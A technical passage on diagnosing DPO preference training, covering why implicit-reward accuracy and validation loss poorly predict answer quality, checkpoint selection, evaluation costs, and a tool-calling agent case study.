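*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether rewards adapt to what a user asks for. It contains 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, with prompts written to make one of the four the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that suits a workshop for teenagers. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly by implicit reward (chance is 50%) and picked the best of four responses 31.1% of the time (chance is 25%).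 An explicit reward model built on the same base model scored 62.7% and 39.3%.

Both models score poorly, and the implicit reward is not far above chance. But the benchmark tests attention to style in synthetic text, which ordinary preference datasets may barely cover. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score leads to a better policy, so the Tülu result is not evidence that the DPO model writes badly.

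### Good classifiers that write badly

Even perfect accuracy on new pairs would not guarantee good answers, because ranking two given responses is a different task from producing one. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and a million wrong ones, and the reference model gives them all the same probability. After training, the correct answer is twice as probable as each wrong one. Both accuracies are then 100% on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, but the policy answers correctly only about twice in a million attempts.

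Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy's implicit reward can put every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a trained policy that ranks every pair correctly may still give one only once in 45 million.

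They confirmed it with the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The same policy never produced a valid route when it had to write one itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

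Most chat prompts are less extreme, since a decent SFT model already gives acceptable answers fairly often. But individual responses are still very unlikely. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about $10^{-43}$. The policy will almost never generate either response in such a pair, so their order matters only to the extent that training on it changes the probability of similar text, which accuracy on the pair does not measure.

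Explicit reward models have a version of this problem too. In the TL;DR replication, Huang and colleagues used their reward models to train policies with PPO. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KLs of about 50 and 85 and scored higher on the training objective than the others. Their summaries ran words together without spaces, and the judge preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward models of that size had classified 63% of the stored pairs correctly, but the summaries in those pairs were nothing like the ones these runs produced.

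Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, however strong the preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares variants of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. The most accurate variant classified more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones. A less accurate variant did better on the strong preferences, and its reward margins matched the true differences in quality more closely. It also beat all the baselines on the paper's overall score. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected it, even though errors on strong preferences are likely to matter more to users.

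### Where accuracy is still useful

Judging by the experiment with 500 prompts, an early rise in ranking accuracy is still a reasonable sign that answers are improving, but the accuracy curve does not show when the win rate starts to fall.

Implicit rewards can also be good enough to label new training data. Lin and colleagues used them in iterative DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses, a reward ranks them, and DPO trains on the result. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a length-controlled win rate of 5.9%, which ordinary DPO raised to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1% when implicit rewards supplied the labels and to 13.9% when an explicit reward model did. The one-point gain from implicit labels is about the size of the standard error for 805 prompts, so it may be noise, but the policy did not get worse from training on its own rankings.

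In the Chatbot Arena experiment with nine DPO models, the accuracy of the separate reward model that labelled the training pairs predicted human votes fairly well. A more accurate labeller produces better training data. The finished policy's implicit reward is a by-product of fitting those labels, so this result gives no reason to expect its accuracy to correlate with human votes in the same way.

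Accuracy is most dependable for detecting runs that have gone wrong. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that has learned something from one performing at chance. An implicit-reward accuracy that stays near 50% for hundreds of updates suggests a learning rate that is far too low, badly formatted prompts or labels that are mostly noise. If accuracy climbs toward 100% on the training pairs but stalls on held-out ones, the policy is memorizing. An accuracy of exactly zero usually means the policy has not changed, because every margin is then zero and the strict definition counts ties as failures.

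This check misses one serious mistake, a script that swaps the chosen and rejected columns in the whole dataset. Training and scoring then both use the reversed preferences, so the logged accuracy rises as it would with correct labels. Testing the policy on a few hundred pairs from a separate source with trusted labels would reveal the error, because the accuracy there should fall below 50%. Reading ten of the model's answers would probably reveal it too.

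## Validation loss and checkpoint choice in the 2026 experiments

Machine learning developers usually choose settings and checkpoints by validation loss, the loss on data held out from training. DPO developers can do the same with held-out preference pairs. Experiments from 2026 tested how well this works for choosing between training settings and for deciding when to stop a run, after a theoretical paper had given reasons to expect problems.

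### How a lower loss can go with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that a policy with a lower DPO loss need not have a higher win rate, for two reasons. First, the loss can fall while probability moves to a bad response that no stored pair contains. Second, the loss measures how closely the reward margins match people's preferences, and a policy can write better answers while its margins match those preferences less closely. This second problem would remain even if every pair contained a fresh response from the policy.

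They illustrate this with a prompt that has only three possible responses, called good, fair and poor. People prefer good to fair 90% of the time and fair to poor 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer good to poor 93% of the time. The reference model gives the responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and it also generates the baseline responses for the win rate. Beta is 1, and the calculation uses exact probabilities, so there is no sampling noise.

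Zhang and Ranganath compare two policies, P and Q, using pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference model. The table adds the loss on ordinary stored pairs, in which both responses come from the reference model, and the policy with the lowest possible loss on those pairs.

| Policy | Good, fair, poor | Loss, fresh pairs | Loss, stored pairs | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
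|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
| P | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Q | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 70.8% | 0.86 |
| Lowest loss on stored pairs | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 68.6% | 0.61 |

P has a lower loss than Q on both kinds of pairs, but Q wins more often and has drifted slightly less. P's lower loss therefore doesn't reflect a better trade-off between quality and drift.

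Most of the difference in validation loss comes from the comparison between the fair and poor responses. P gives the fair response such a low probability that its implicit reward is 1.8 below the poor response's. Q ranks the two correctly, but its margin of 3.5 implies that 97% of people prefer the fair response, when only 60% do. Q's overconfidence results in a higher loss on this comparison (1.44) than P's wrong ranking does (1.22). The win rate doesn't penalize overconfidence, and Q's is higher because Q almost never generates the poor response.

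The loss on the stored pairs is even more misleading. P and Q both beat the reference model about 70% of the time, but both have a higher loss than it does, so a developer watching the loss would conclude that training had made the model worse. The policy with the lowest loss wins slightly less often than P or Q but has also drifted less, which is the intended trade-off at a beta of 1.

A hand-picked case with three responses proves that such reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how often they happen in training. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that the problem is specific to losses like DPO's. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with many variants of reinforcement learning that maximize a form of win rate, with a KL penalty. Across those runs, a better training loss went with a higher win rate on test prompts.

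### The Qwen3 sweep

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tested validation loss on real models. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. Every size used the same nine core settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Extra settings brought the total to 70 runs, each lasting one epoch of about 2,030 updates. The team then computed each final model's loss on 1,300 held-out pairs.

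Eleven benchmarks served as the gold measure. Four were chat benchmarks scored by judge models: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, and an Elo rating from comparisons with other chat models. The other seven were static benchmarks with fixed answers or rules, covering science questions, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. The team standardized the scores on each benchmark and averaged them to give each setting a chat score, a static score and an overall score.

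To measure how bad a choice was, they used normalized regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

A regret of 0 means the rule picked the best setting, and 1 means it picked the worst. If the best setting scores 1.2, the worst −0.8 and the chosen one 0.2, the regret is 0.5.

Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 overall. If scores are spread evenly between best and worst, picking a setting at random gives an average regret of 0.5. Validation loss was therefore about as good as random choice, and not clearly worse, because the average of five random picks has a standard error of about 0.13.

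At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best model would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. The best DPO model was 176 points above the SFT model. The worst was roughly 119 points below the SFT model and would beat it only about a third of the time.

Regret depends on a single pick per model size, while rank correlation uses all the settings. The rank correlations were also weak. Pooled over the sizes, lower loss had a correlation of 0.10 with static scores and 0.18 with chat scores. With 70 runs, the standard error of each is roughly 0.12, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

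### Comparing losses at the same beta

Part of the problem could be that the runs had different betas, which put their losses on different scales. Changing beta can even move a policy's loss from below the untrained model's 0.69 to above it, without changing the text the policy writes. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of pairs correctly by implicit reward, and the log-ratio difference is 50 nats in size on every pair. With a beta of 0.01, the margins are 0.5 or −0.5 and the average loss is 0.62, which is better than the untrained model's. With a beta of 0.04, the margins are 2 or −2 and the average loss is 0.73, which is worse.

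The team therefore also ranked the learning rates separately within each beta and pooled those ranks. They did the same for implicit-reward accuracy on the training pairs. In the table, a positive number means lower loss or higher accuracy went with better scores. The chat and static columns average the correlations with the individual benchmarks.

| Model size | Loss and chat benchmarks | Loss and static benchmarks | Loss and overall score | Loss and overall score, fixed beta | Accuracy and overall score, fixed beta |
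|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Fixing beta improved the correlation at 14 billion parameters but worsened it at 0.6 billion. With three learning rates at each of three betas, two unrelated rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The observed values, from −0.67 to 0.67, are therefore compatible with no relationship at any size, or with a modest one that varies between sizes. They do show that differences in beta are not the whole explanation.

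The accuracy results are harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy ranked the learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest model sizes, but not at the larger ones. A plausible explanation is that a higher learning rate makes the policy fit the training pairs better at every size, while answer quality peaks and then falls. The best learning rates for the small models were near the top of the tested range, so accuracy and answer quality rose together. The larger models had their best chat scores at much lower rates, and going above those rates increased accuracy but made the answers worse. This would match the Pythia experiments, where accuracy or ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had started to fall.

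The team also ran an earlier search that chose settings by minimizing validation loss, with 20 runs at each size and betas up to 1. The run with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat benchmarks. This is better than in the main sweep, but the wider range probably included more obviously bad settings. Such settings are easy to reject by any measure, and a very bad worst score also makes the regret of every other choice smaller. Still, the lowest-loss run at 1.7 billion parameters ranked 16th of 18 on chat. At 14 billion, the lowest-loss run used a learning rate about eleven times the one that gave the best chat score in the main sweep, though the two experiments started from different SFT models.

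### Chat scores, static scores and the choice of judge

A low correlation between validation loss and benchmark scores counts against the loss only if the benchmarks are consistent with each other. The next table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks within each group, the correlation between two judges' chat rankings, and the learning rates with the best scores.

| Model size | Agreement, chat benchmarks | Agreement, static benchmarks | Agreement between judges | Best learning rate for chat (millionths) | Best learning rate for static (millionths) |
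|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 4 |

Scores on the seven static benchmarks hardly agreed with each other, since a setting that helps with mathematics can lower scores on common-sense questions. No single number could have predicted all seven well, so the validation loss's correlation of 0.10 with static scores is only weak evidence against it. Scores on the chat benchmarks did agree with each other, so the loss's weak correlation with them is a more serious failure.

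Chat and static scores also peaked at different settings at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. These were the highest and lowest rates tested at that size, so the true optima could be even further apart. Which checkpoint is best therefore depends on which abilities matter to the developer.

The two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the same answers. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, their rankings of the nine core settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98, so it matters little which judge a developer uses at these sizes. At 0.6 billion, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to rank. The setting with the lowest validation loss at that size ranked worst on chat according to the Qwen judge, but the Gemma judge ranked the settings very differently,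 so this result may depend on the choice of judge.

The two judges could still share a bias, and an experiment with Llama models gives some reason for concern. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo rating had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with one another, but AlpacaEval's correlations with them were all negative, between −0.17 and −0.42. The team suspects this is because AlpacaEval's judge gives a one-token verdict without any reasoning. AlpacaEval was also the only one of the four with a length-controlled score, so differences in answer length may be another cause.

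### Short runs as a preview

Evaluating partly trained models predicted the final ranking of settings much better than the loss did. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the team ranked the settings by overall score and compared this ranking with the final one. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63. At 4 billion parameters, the setting with the best score after 600 updates was also the best at the end.

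Reusing the best setting from another model was far less reliable. The best core setting at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. Changing the dataset caused similar problems. The team repeated the nine core settings on UltraFeedback, and at 8 and 14 billion parameters the best setting for the original data was the worst one for UltraFeedback.

Training nine settings to the 30% mark and finishing only the best three takes about as much training as 4.8 full runs, instead of nine. Keeping three candidates is safer than keeping one, especially for larger models, where the early ranking is less accurate.

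Checking too early can also give misleading rankings. After 200 updates, the chat rankings of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were very different from their final order. Those models had only just reached their full learning rate, which rose over the first tenth of the run. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking at 1.7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.08 with the final one after 96 of about 469 updates, and 0.72 after 144. Rankings of Llama models were useful at around 20% of a run, so 20% to 30% is a reasonable point to check, with a second check before discarding close competitors.

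The early checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate was scheduled to decline over the full epoch. A developer who wants the same preview should start each run with its full schedule and stop it early. A short run that completes its own schedule would not reproduce these conditions, because its learning rate would decline faster.

Automatically stopping weak runs had mixed results. The team simulated several search methods on surfaces fitted to the logged runs, with enough time for about 16 full runs. ASHA, which stops weak candidates early, clearly beat random search on two of the four surfaces. CQR, which finishes every run but uses the results to choose the next setting, beat random search on all four.

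The sweep used only one training seed per setting, which is an important limitation. Some of the differences between settings must be due to chance, which would weaken the correlation between final scores and any other signal, including the loss. Using one seed could also make short runs seem better at predicting final scores than they are, because an early checkpoint and the final model share the same chance effects.

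### Stopping a run at the lowest loss

The Qwen3 results concern the choice between settings, but a developer also has to decide which checkpoint to keep. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested this second choice in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with DPO and low-rank adapters, and compared each epoch's model with the initial one using AlpacaEval 2.

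Every model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates. Beta was constant within each run, so differences in the scale of the loss cannot explain this.

Even if all the checkpoints were equally good, the one with the lowest loss would usually fall short of the highest measured win rate, because noise would put another checkpoint first. With standard errors of around 1.5 points, a shortfall of two or three points would mean little. The tendency for win rate to rise with loss is more informative, because chance alone would not favour that direction.

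Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss can stop a run too late or too early. In the dialogue experiment by Chen and colleagues, the loss was still falling after the win rate had started to drop, so this rule would have stopped the run too late. In a run of several epochs, it would stop too early if the loss started to rise while answers were still improving. A fixed correction, such as always stopping a little before the minimum, would therefore not work.

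Barla and colleagues use the result to argue for a different algorithm, PEPO, which trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses they agree on. With enough policies, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. But splitting the data among too many policies lowered the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter models, so developers still have to tune the number of policies.

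### The cost of measuring quality during training

A developer can check the quality of a model's answers by saving checkpoints and sampling from them while training continues. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor that quality at training time. Their own paper plots win rates for each epoch and compares several methods, each at its best epoch.

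By a rough estimate, sampling takes little compute compared with training. Suppose a developer trains for one epoch on 60,000 pairs, and each prompt with one of its two responses is about 500 tokens long. Training then processes 60 million tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, and the reference model adds two. Generating 400-token answers to 805 prompts at each of five checkpoints produces 1.6 million tokens, and each takes about two operations per parameter. Sampling therefore accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic. Its share of the time is higher, because models generate tokens one after another and use the hardware less efficiently. At the price of AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, the 4,025 verdicts would cost about $55.

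Thorough evaluation takes much more compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, evaluating about ten checkpoints per run with eleven benchmarks and two judges took 29% of the 11,849 GPU-hours used for training and evaluation. For the short UltraFeedback runs, the share was 47%. Even in those runs, the whole suite took only about 1.4 GPU-hours per checkpoint for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 18 GPU-hours to train each setting. A developer who uses one judge and one set of prompts would need a small fraction of that evaluation time.

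Precision is a bigger obstacle than cost. By the earlier calculations, 805 prompts are enough to detect a sharp decline like the one Barla and colleagues found, but not to locate the exact peak. A sensible procedure is to evaluate a few widely spaced checkpoints, compare the best two directly on more prompts, and report the final win rate on prompts not used to choose the checkpoint. Reusing the same prompts tends to inflate the win rate, because the chosen checkpoint may have scored best on them partly by chance.

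### The chosen reward in a tool-calling agent

For an agent that calls software tools, the software can check whether a task succeeded, so no judge is needed. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on customer-service tasks from the tau2-bench benchmark. The tasks cover airlines, shops, telecoms and banking, and the reward depends mostly on the final state of the database or on other automatic checks.

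The training set had only 161 preference pairs, all from the agent's own attempts. Tang compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, found the point where they diverged, and marked the successful attempt's next action as chosen and the failed attempt's as rejected. Tang then tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of updates, and evaluated the results on all 375 tasks. The paper gives the training metrics for three of the combinations.

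| Beta | Learning rate (millionths) | Updates | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | best overall reward |
| 0.20 | 5 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking reward fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The model with the largest margin and the highest accuracy lost abilities it had before DPO. Accuracy could not distinguish the three models, because its standard error would be about 2 points even with all 161 pairs. The margin was misleading because it grew as the rejected actions lost probability faster than the chosen ones. Subtracting the margin from the chosen reward gives average rejected rewards of −2.80, −4.21 and −6.21. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a healthy checkpoint among the 16 configurations.

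This appears to conflict with the Pythia summarization sweep, where the chosen summaries lost probability while the win rate was still improving. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so the chosen one can lose probability to others that are just as good. A given step of a booking may have only one correct tool call, with one correct set of arguments. If that call becomes less probable, the lost probability mostly goes to mistakes. The one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues showed the same contrast between harmless and harmful shifts.

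Whether the chosen reward falls also depends on where the data came from. The forward-KL argument for a falling chosen reward assumes a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Tang's chosen actions were instead successes selected from the model's own attempts. DPO could shift probability from the failures to those successes, so the chosen reward could be positive.

Zero is still a fragile threshold, since the best model's chosen reward was only 0.03. The two failing models in the table had also trained for longer, one of them at a higher learning rate, so the chosen reward may only have shown which models had moved too far. DPO raised the average reward only from 0.338 to 0.355 over three rounds of the benchmark, a gain of about one standard error before accounting for both versions attempting the same tasks. Choosing the best of 16 configurations on those same tasks probably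 inflated the gain. The evidence for the collapses is stronger than the evidence for the gain, so the chosen reward looks more useful for rejecting damaged models than for finding the best one.

None of the logged metrics would have revealed another of Tang's failures. The agent's prompt included a guide to the order for calling its tools, but an early version of the training pairs left the guide out. When the DPO model was deployed with the guide, its reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The loss, margins and accuracy are all computed on the dataset's prompts, so they cannot reveal a mismatch with the prompts used in deployment. Running a checkpoint on a few dozen tasks with the real prompt might have exposed the mismatch before the full evaluation.
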